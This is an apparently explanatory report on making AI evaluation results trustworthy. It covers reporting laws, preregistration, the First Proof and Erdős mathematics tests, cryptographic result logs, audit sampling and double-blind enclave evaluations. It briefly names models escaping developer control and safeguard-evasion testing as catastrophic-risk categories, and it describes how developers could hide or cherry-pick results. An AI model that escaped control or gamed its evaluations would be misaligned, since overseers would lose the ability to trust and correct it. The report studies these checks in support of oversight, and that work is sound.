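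Suppose a developer uses 100 secret questions to test whether its model gives expert-level help with a dangerous biological task. Its own rule is to add safeguards if the model scores 85% or more. It could publish the following without revealing anything useful to an attacker:

| What the developer withholds | What it can publish instead |
|---|---|
| The questions and answers | How many there are, who wrote them, how experts checked them, and perhaps a harmless invented example |
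| The prompts that got past the safeguards | That testers tried to get past them, how long they tried, and whether they succeeded |
| The model's answers | The score, its margin of error, and the 85% threshold |
| The testers' working notes | Which organisation ran the test, on which version of the model, and its ties to the developer |
| Anything else | The reason for withholding it, and who outside the company has seen it |

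If the model answers 83 of the 100 questions correctly, the developer can truthfully report a score below the 85% threshold. But the Canadian guidance, which uses the same score as an example, gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so the model might well have scored above 85% on another set of similar questions. A developer that published only "below the threshold" would hide this uncertainty and make the result look more reassuring than it is.

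If even the score is sensitive, the developer could publish only whether the model scored above or below the threshold and whether the margin of error crosses it. Readers would have to trust the developer about the rest, unless someone else had seen the full result or the developer could prove claims about it cryptographically.

Chemical and biological evaluations of AI models have their own reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025). It sets out 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of reporting that McCaslin and colleagues consider exemplary. They wrote it because developers' reports often don't contain enough information for outsiders to judge how good a test was. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist when they write a report, and outsiders can use them to grade one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies them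 to three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard.

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmark tests in chemistry and biology. It can improve what readers learn about each reported test, but they can't use the checklist to find out whether the developer left out other tests it ran.

### Which laws apply

Three US states have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Only California's SB 53 was in force in December 2026.

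New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an early version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The New York State Senate (2026) printed the replacement text in January, and it became law on 27 March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its independent audit requirement starts a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could still change that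 standard.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a code of practice. Under the code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, developers that sign up give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of these models, including evaluation results and random samples of the inputs and outputs behind them. They need to publish at most a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

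The table gives answers to four questions about each regime and about a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Regime | Must developers list every evaluation? | Who sees the unredacted version? | Must developers explain redactions? | Maximum penalty for a misleading omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | No public list; a detailed report to the AI Office | The AI Office | Not in the public summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |
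| California | No, only summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Nobody outside the company by right | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The same as California | Nobody outside the company by right | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | The same, in machine-readable form | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
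| White House accord | No duty to publish | A board committee receives reports from internal teams and auditors | No rule | None |

### Summaries instead of lists

The three states require a transparency report when a company releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in its system card.

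"Catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Scores in mathematics, coding or science don't count as assessments of catastrophic risk, so a company is as free as before to choose which ones to publish. The laws would have required nothing of OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release, which contained no assessments of such risks and came from an unreleased model.

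The duty also covers only assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework, the document that explains how it manages these risks. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests for dangerous abilities, 30 because its framework calls for them and ten as research. It has to summarise the 30 and their results, though it could do so in a few paragraphs. It doesn't have to mention the other ten.

If two of those ten went badly and the developer announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk, the announcement could break the law's ban on materially misleading statements. A more careful statement, such as "No assessment under our framework reached a danger threshold", would be true and much harder to challenge.

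The early New York text was stricter on this point. It would have required developers to record the specific tests and results used in any assessment required by the law or their own safety protocol, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing. They would have had to keep that record while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Developers would not have had to publish the record, but an investigator could have compared it with their public claims. The replacement text does not require such a record.

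The EU's random samples show the AI Office how a model usually behaved, whereas a developer that chooses its own examples can pick the most harmless ones. Members of the public who read only the summary don't get this protection against selective examples.

### Redactions and results that never appear

All three states require a developer that redacts a published document to explain what kind of information it removed and why, unless the explanation would reveal the secret. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. These are good rules because readers can at least see that something is missing and judge whether the reason sounds plausible.

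The redaction rules apply only to information that a developer removes from a document. A developer doesn't have to mention a test outside its framework. If it leaves one out, it has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain the omission or keep the result. A developer that wants to hide such a test therefore does better to omit it than to redact it.

California and New York don't give officials a general right to read what a developer has redacted. The early text of New York's law would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read the developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Large developers in all three states must send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

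Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers from 2028 to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with their publication duties. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. To protect secrets, the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

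An auditor with that access could compare the published summaries with the assessments behind them, which nobody outside the company can do under the other two state laws. The auditor must write a report on whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and explain what information the audit covered. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, but it makes the redactions itself, and the state gets only the redacted copy. The law doesn't require the auditor to rerun any tests or say how many the developer ran.

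California also considered requiring independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

### Penalties for leaving something out

The current state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. None of them mentions omissions, although the early version of New York's law expressly banned knowing and materially misleading omissions in the required documents. The attorney general can also seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a compliant report, so leaving out an assessment made under its framework can be a violation even if nothing in the report is misleading. For a test outside the framework, the attorney general would have to show that leaving it out made one of the developer's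 statements misleading.

The penalties are also small for these companies. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, roughly the smallest that faces the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut New York's maximums by 90%, which brought them closer to California's. Under the early version, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and each later one $30 million. The EU's maximum is much higher, and it applies to incomplete as well as misleading answers when the Commission requests information. However, that rule covers answers to regulators and doesn't make every gap in a public summary an offence.

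An attorney general also has to find out that a summary left out a test, most likely from an employee who works on serious safety risks. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing these employees for reporting violations to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to journalists or the public. New York's replacement text has no such protection.

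### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system.

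As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord has auditors report to the board committee. None of the four commitments involves publishing anything. If an auditor found that a company had ignored a failed test, the directors would learn about it, but the accord wouldn't oblige them to tell anyone else.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could therefore announce that they had passed an independent audit after very different tests. The companies in the accord promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If they agreed on a common format for reporting tests, legislators could adopt it.

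### Hiding embarrassment and discouraging tests

Developers could use any exception for dangerous results to hide embarrassing ones. In tests of dangerous abilities, the same result is often both. If a model gives expert help with a weapon, its developer looks careless, and the details of that help are unsafe to publish. A reader who sees only a redacted paragraph can't tell whether the developer withheld the text mainly for safety or to avoid embarrassment, and the developer's own staff may not be sure either.

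There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, because measuring it requires access to what companies withheld. California's legislators found in SB 53 that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient to protect the public, but that finding doesn't establish why. The Hugging Face investigators' statement about OpenAI's redactions is reassuring about one report, but OpenAI knew that outsiders could contradict that report, so the statement is much weaker evidence about redactions that no outsider has checked.

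The opposite worry is that developers who must publish bad results will run gentler tests or fewer of them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming, but doesn't cite a case. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026 and the other two state laws haven't taken effect, so there has been little time to see whether developers test less.

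The state laws limit this risk in two ways. A large developer has to comply with its own framework, so skipping a test that the framework promises is a violation. Officials also receive the summaries about internal use in confidence, which gives a company less reason to fear what it might find. However, each company writes its own framework, so one that dislikes publicity can promise fewer tests in the next version, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

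The risk of discouraging tests seems greatest for exploratory research, where staff try unusual attacks and most of the results are hard to interpret. A rule that forced companies to publish every such attempt could seriously discourage this work. The risk is much smaller for tests that a company has already committed to run, because cancelling one to avoid a bad result would break the law. Developers could publish a complete list of these committed tests, with each outcome against a threshold and a reason for anything missing, and report exploratory work to officials in confidence. A company might then relabel an awkward test as exploratory, so an auditor would need to see both groups.

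New York could introduce such a list without passing another law. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's financial regulator and lets it consider additional publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency.

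## Does fixing the tests and the reporting in advance prevent selection?

Publicly committing to a list of tests restrains a developer only if it can't change the list after seeing the scores. Preregistration addresses this problem. Before they know any results, researchers file a dated public plan stating what they will test, how they will score it and what they will report.

### What researchers record, and who checks it

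Medicine has the most developed version of the procedure.

1. Before the first patient joins a trial, the researchers enter it in a public register, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. They state the treatment, the number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked.
2. The register dates the entry and keeps every later version, so changes stay visible.
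3. The researchers run the trial and submit a paper. Since 2005 leading medical journals have made early registration a condition of publication.
4. Somebody compares the paper with the register. Editors and reviewers can do this, but often nobody does.

Psychologists usually file their plans on websites such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. Some go further and write a registered report. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and, if it approves, promises to publish the study whatever the results. Afterwards, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan. The researchers then have little reason to hide a disappointing result, because it can't prevent publication.

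For an AI evaluation, a comparable plan would name the model version, the benchmark, the prompt, the supporting software, the number of runs, the budget and the scores the developer will publish.

### The evidence from medicine and psychology

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues measured how selectively antidepressant trials were published. They traced 74 trials, covering 12 drugs, that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had the plans and results for each trial, so the researchers could compare its verdict with what doctors could read in journals.

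| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials a doctor could find in the journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The drugs' effects also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

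Both records describe the same trials, so this is strong evidence of selective reporting, although Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether authors had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. The companies had filed their plans with a regulator, but selection happened anyway because doctors saw only the journals, so the comparison isn't evidence that registration works.

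In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to publicly register that outcome in advance, only two (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, which the researchers could have reported as the main result if they hadn't already registered a different one.

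This comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall. Nobody assigned trials at random to register or not, and other things changed over the same decades. For instance, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for new treatments to improve outcomes.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen standard papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, which researchers often do when they doubt the original finding. But even among the 30 that tested something new, only half got a positive result. The comparison can't show that the format caused the difference, because researchers chose it themselves and may prefer it for riskier hypotheses. That could explain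 part of the 52-point gap, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

Registration also achieves little if nobody checks papers against the register. In a project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with its registered plan. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added 5.4 undeclared outcomes. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

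COMPare had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure how much worse reporting would have been without registers. But authors were still switching outcomes ten years after the journals began to require registration, and the team could detect this only because the registers existed.

### First Proof's ten problems

Two mathematics tests in 2026 applied parts of this procedure to AI. On 5 February, 11 mathematicians published the ten First Proof problems and gave everyone about a week to try them. Each problem had a proof of roughly five pages or less that nobody had posted online. No developer could have practised on the problems beforehand, but one could have tried them during the week and not reported a bad result.

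OpenAI and Google both posted answers to all ten problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians had already found possible gaps in at least one of those six when *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reported his claim. Six days after posting its answers, OpenAI conceded that its proof of problem 2 was wrong and said that at least five of the others were probably right.

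*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted six proofs from Google's system, Aletheia. Experts disagreed about one of the six. The totals changed partly because the organisers had not set a grading scheme. Abouzaid and colleagues had warned that, partly for this reason, the problem set was not yet a benchmark.

The two companies together appear to have solved eight problems at least partially, while the public managed three (Howlett, 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Better unreleased models could explain the gap, but so could undisclosed help from mathematicians.

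The number of problems was public, but OpenAI still had many other choices to make. It used successive versions of a model that was still in training. Its researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and they asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. Its score of five out of ten therefore reflects several attempts and some expert help. Google said that nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work, but the organisers could not verify this.

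The problems were also less new than the organisers had hoped. A nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed, and an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a proof sketch for problem 1.

### How the later rounds changed the rules

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. The organisers kept most of its rules for a third round in October.

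| | First round (February) | Second round (June) | Third round (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Eligible systems | Any | Public models, or open-source software that calls them | The same |
| Time limit | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human help | Forbidden but not checked | None after the start | None after the start |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | 30 referees, who didn't know which system wrote which proof | 30 referees, with a penalty for wrong answers |

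Entrants to the second round had to agree beforehand that the organisers could publish all the answers, code and logs on 10 June, so nobody could withdraw a bad result. A Princeton system apparently malfunctioned during the run, which its developers regretted, but its scores stayed in the report. Another entrant, ProofCouncil, has a blank for problem 6 because its calls to OpenAI's model kept timing out, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry. Readers can find this small inconsistency because the organisers recorded it.

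The mathematicians who supplied the problems also recorded in advance how hard and how original they thought the solutions were. Richard Schwartz had adapted his problem from a theorem he had already published. He wrote that someone who didn't know his proof might need years, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof, and some of them didn't cite it. Schwartz's statements make it harder for a developer to present these solutions as original, or for a sceptic to claim afterwards that the problem was always easy.

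The totals differ even though the grades were published. The developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), counts six problems solved by their system and four by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. First Proof (2026) reported in October that each system's score had risen by two, to nine and seven, which implies earlier scores of seven and five. The developers' lists of passes and failures omit problem 10, which may explain the difference.

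Before the second round, the organisers also tried the candidate problems on several slightly weaker models, and kept ten that none of those models could solve. A random sample of the small theorems mathematicians need would probably have produced higher scores. The results still allow a comparison between systems, but a score of seven out of ten doesn't measure the share of such theorems that AI can prove.

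### Sixty-eight Erdős problems on a fixed budget

First Proof's problems had known solutions, whereas Epoch AI applied fixed rules to unsolved problems in September 2026. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) expresses the usual claim about AI and mathematics as a template: some tools can do some research tasks, at some expense, with some supervision and some success rate. Epoch specified these details before it scored the models.

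*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 conjectures. Thomas Bloom chose them from the 652 problems still open on his Erdős website, looking for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

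Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists these results in a separate table, with a warning that they are not a benchmark score.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution | Counts towards the score? |
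|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

Astra solved two of the 68 problems, which suggests that it solves about 3% of problems of this kind in a single $300 attempt. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, including the failures. Astra would probably solve the same two problems in a second benchmark run, because it solved both every time Epoch tried them, always for less than $300.

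Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once before Epoch stopped paying for attempts. This isn't a success rate for any particular budget, because the conjectures got different amounts of money and different numbers of attempts. Epoch tried 56 of the remaining 63 between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

A developer reporting the same work could have counted only the cheapest successful attempts at the five problems, which cost $1,586 in total, under 1% of what Epoch spent. It could then have truthfully announced that its model had solved five important open problems for less than $1,600.

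The budget rule also determined whether one disproof counted. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch used an older model's prices, which gave each attempt nearly twice the intended budget. During this run, Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. Epoch left the disproof out of the score because it cost $405 and the limit was $300, although counting it would have made a better headline. The correction isn't perfect, since Astra was shown the wrong remaining budget and might otherwise have paced its work differently. But Epoch explained all this, so readers who would count the disproof can use a score of three out of 68.

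Epoch announced the list of problems and the first scores on the same day, so readers have to trust that Bloom chose the problems before anyone tested Astra on them. For later models, the published list is a dated record of that choice. The list also helps outsiders judge results from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release, so that release solved at most a quarter of the list.

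### How a developer could still select

A large medical trial takes years and thousands of patients, so hardly anyone runs one in secret to see how it will turn out before registering it. An AI developer can run an evaluation in secret overnight, see the results, and then register it. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems in First Proof's second round cost $117.

Suppose a developer privately tests its model on 12 benchmarks and beats its main rival on five. It then registers a plan to run those five, runs them again and publishes every score from the second run. Rerunning the tests removes the advantage of lucky scores, but readers still see up to five wins and none of the seven losses. The registration also makes the selection look rigorous.

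*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes registering a test in advance for models that have not yet been released. "P-hacking" means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The researchers first ran a pilot on 14 existing models, each in 11 configurations. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds. They also registered a rule for choosing future models, which covered mid-tier conversational models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released after that date. Six models later qualified, and the researchers tested all six. They couldn't have tried the test on those models before registering it, because the models weren't available yet.

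Fixing the tests and the reporting in advance works for outsiders, but a developer has its own next model long before the public does and could test it before registering a plan. To prevent this, the developer could register its plan before training begins, or let outsiders write new problems and run the test, as First Proof does. The developer could still abandon a model that did badly, but that would leave a registered plan without results.

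A developer could also register many plans and mention only the one that worked. If each of 20 independent plans has a 5% chance of showing an improvement that isn't real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A register prevents this only if outsiders can find every plan a developer has filed and see which ones have no results. AsPredicted, which the researchers in the last example used, keeps a plan private until an author releases it. That protects researchers' ideas, but a register meant to expose selection should publish each plan automatically after a fixed time.

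Registration also doesn't make anyone take the test. Google answered all ten First Proof problems in February, but it entered none of the systems in the second round and none of the five listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Only publicly available models were eligible, which may have ruled out the system Google used in February, so its absence doesn't show that it was avoiding a bad score.

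The same rule kept out the unreleased models behind OpenAI's most striking claims. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers turned down offers to test such models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use. The aim is sensible, but the rule leaves the claims that most need checking without an independent test. Once a company sells access to a model, it has less power to avoid independent testing, since evaluators can usually buy access.

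### Who asks for preregistration in AI?

AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) argued that they should. The paper acknowledges that researchers who have tried preregistration report more stress and longer projects, though they recommend it overall. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that journals and conferences should at least require authors to say whether they preregistered and, if not, why. It also says reviewers should ask how many configurations the authors tried, which would help even when there is no plan.

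Reuel and colleagues apply the idea to the people who build benchmarks. On their reporting form, builders state whether they published a dated plan before constructing the test, including how they would choose and exclude tasks. Without such a plan, builders could drop tasks after seeing which models fail them. All of these are proposals or questions on a form, so a developer can ignore them without breaking any rule.

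Some researchers already preregister voluntarily. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, registered its inclusion criteria and analysis plan on the Open Science Framework and lists its departures from them. It says the plan is dated before the preprint appeared, but a plan protects against selection only if the researchers filed it earlier still, before they saw the results.

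## How can outsiders check results that stay private?

A developer can prove when it wrote a test plan without revealing it. It publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a document's contents, and reveals the document later if it needs to. The same technique works for results that are dangerous to publish or that would spoil a test. More elaborate methods let outsiders check that a private result is true, but showing that the developer ran no other tests is much harder.

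### Committing to a log of results

Commitments rely on hash functions, which turn any document into a short code called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash under a standard function such as SHA-256, so a developer that publishes a document's hash can't later pass off a different document as the original.

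A hash alone wouldn't keep a score secret. If the score is a whole percentage, a reader could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The developer prevents this by adding a long random value to the score before hashing it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for pricing AI training data, uses this method to commit to a model's parameters.

A developer with many results can combine their hashes in a tree and publish only one code for all of them. Suppose its log has four entries:

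| Entry | Result | Hash of the entry and its random value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics: 71% correct | h₁ |
| 2 | Coding: 64% correct | h₂ |
| 3 | False statements: 4% of answers | h₃ |
| 4 | Help with biological weapons: 38% correct | h₄ |

The developer hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄. It then hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get a final hash, called the root, and publishes it.

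A month later, the developer wants to prove its result on false statements. It gives the reader entry 3, that entry's random value, h₄ and h₁₂. The reader then does three calculations:

1. Hash entry 3 with its random value, which gives h₃.
2. Hash h₃ with h₄, which gives h₃₄.
3. Hash h₁₂ with h₃₄ and compare the outcome with the published root.

If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the developer published the root and hasn't changed since. The reader learns nothing about the other three results.

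This structure, called a Merkle tree, stays practical for long logs. OpenAI would have to supply only 12 hashes to prove one entry in a log of the 4,000 problems in its October release. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for the actions of AI agents, cites a design in which the proof for a log of 80 million events is 3 kilobytes.

To show that it planned its tests in advance, the developer has to publish one root for the plans before testing and another for the results afterwards. It should also number the entries, as *OVIG* (2026) does in a scheme for checking how a company trained a model, and publish how many there are. If there are 20 numbered plans and only 17 results, outsiders can ask about the other three without seeing any of them.

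A commitment doesn't show that an entry is true. If the model scored 64% in mathematics and somebody wrote 71% in the log, the false figure would still pass every check above. A commitment also doesn't show that the log is complete, because the developer could have left out a fifth test before building the tree. The developer could also commit to several different logs and later open whichever one looks best.

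Public append-only logs make some of these tricks harder. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and a system called Certificate Transparency records those certificates in public Merkle trees. Anyone can check that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older one. If developers had to register their roots in such a log, an extra root would at least be visible.

### Auditing a random sample

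An auditor can test whether the entries are true by comparing some of them with the underlying evidence, such as the model's saved answers. The auditor doesn't need to check everything. If a share f of the entries is false and the auditor draws n entries at random, each draw misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The formula is slightly pessimistic for a short log, because the auditor never draws the same entry twice.

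| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 60 draws find at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

The number of entries an auditor needs to sample hardly depends on the length of the log. Sixty random entries are enough to detect a 5% rate of false entries whether the log has 4,000 entries or 4 million, so a small team can audit a large developer. But if one entry in 4,000 is false, a random sample of 60 has only a 1.5% chance of including it, however important it is. An auditor should therefore always check headline results and any result close to a danger threshold, and sample the rest.

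The developer mustn't choose the sample, because it could keep drawing until it got a harmless one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes a solution for owners of private benchmarks who want to prove that their questions are good without publishing them all. The owner first commits to the questions. A randomness beacon, a public source of random numbers that no single party can control or predict, then determines which ones are inspected.

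The paper names two main attacks. In the first, the owner sees the random numbers, builds a convenient set of questions and claims to have committed to it earlier. In the second, the owner registers several sets and shows only the best. The proposal therefore has several independent servers record when each commitment arrived. This creates a smaller problem, because network delays can make two servers assign the same commitment to different draws. A log of evaluation results would need the same protections.

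### The completeness problem

An auditor who samples entries from an incomplete log can't find the missing results. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, deletes the 200 worst results, and commits to an accurate log of the remaining 800. The auditor could check all 800 and find nothing wrong, because the deleted results aren't in the log.

To detect the deletion, the auditor needs a second record that the evaluation team doesn't control. Every run of a model uses computing time, which leaves traces in the company's scheduling software and in its cloud bills or internal accounts. The auditor can add up the computing time for the runs in the log and compare it with the total in those records.

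For OpenAI's October mathematics release, for example, one three-hour attempt at each problem would add up to 12,000 hours. If records showed 48,000 hours, that would suggest that the model made about four attempts at each problem, or that failed attempts ran much longer than successful ones. OpenAI would then have to explain the difference.

A small version of this check already exists. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' work, published its spending records and a file for every candidate answer. A reader can compare the two, although the researchers compiled both. An auditor inside a company should get the bills directly from the cloud provider or the finance department.

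Spending records work best for detecting expensive tests. Nobody would notice a $117 run, like the one on First Proof's second round, in a large developer's accounts. Staff could also record an evaluation as debugging or training. Comparing totals can therefore catch a developer that hides thousands of long runs, but probably not one that hides a single short benchmark.

Another approach is to count every attempt from the moment it starts, even if nobody finishes it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes this for auditing AI systems that do research. The auditor fixes in advance the total chance of a false positive that it will accept, and each audit uses up part of that total. If the total is 5% and each audit uses 1%, the developer gets five tries and can't dismiss a failed one as practice. This requires somebody other than the developer to see each audit begin.

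### Secret tests on secret models

Auditors can check a log only if they can see the evidence behind its entries, but the evaluator and the company whose model is being tested may both object to sharing it. An evaluator with secret questions doesn't want to send them to the company, because they could end up in the next model's training data. The company doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because they are worth a lot of money and could be dangerous if stolen.

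Secure hardware is one way around this problem. Some chips can create an enclave, a part of the machine that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. This signed statement is called an attestation. An outsider can compare the hash with that of software they have inspected, and send data to the enclave only if the two match.

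On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had used enclaves to test one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in two evaluations. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

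Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure, which uses PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined.

1. One party starts an enclave on a rented machine. In the pilot, this was a Google Cloud machine with one Nvidia H100 chip.
2. Both parties check the attestation to confirm which software is running.
3. The company uploads its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its questions and its own code, all encrypted.
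4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret passages if the software confirms that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on, or to both.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. The evaluation went well beyond a 2024 trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic staff, which used OpenAI's old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

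The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no scores, so the public learned that a double-blind evaluation is possible, but not how safe the model was. Publishing the overall scores wouldn't have exposed the questions, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to publish the result.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the full design. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect everything that ran. Outsiders can't rebuild the exact operating system that ran in the enclave to confirm that it matches its published source code. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

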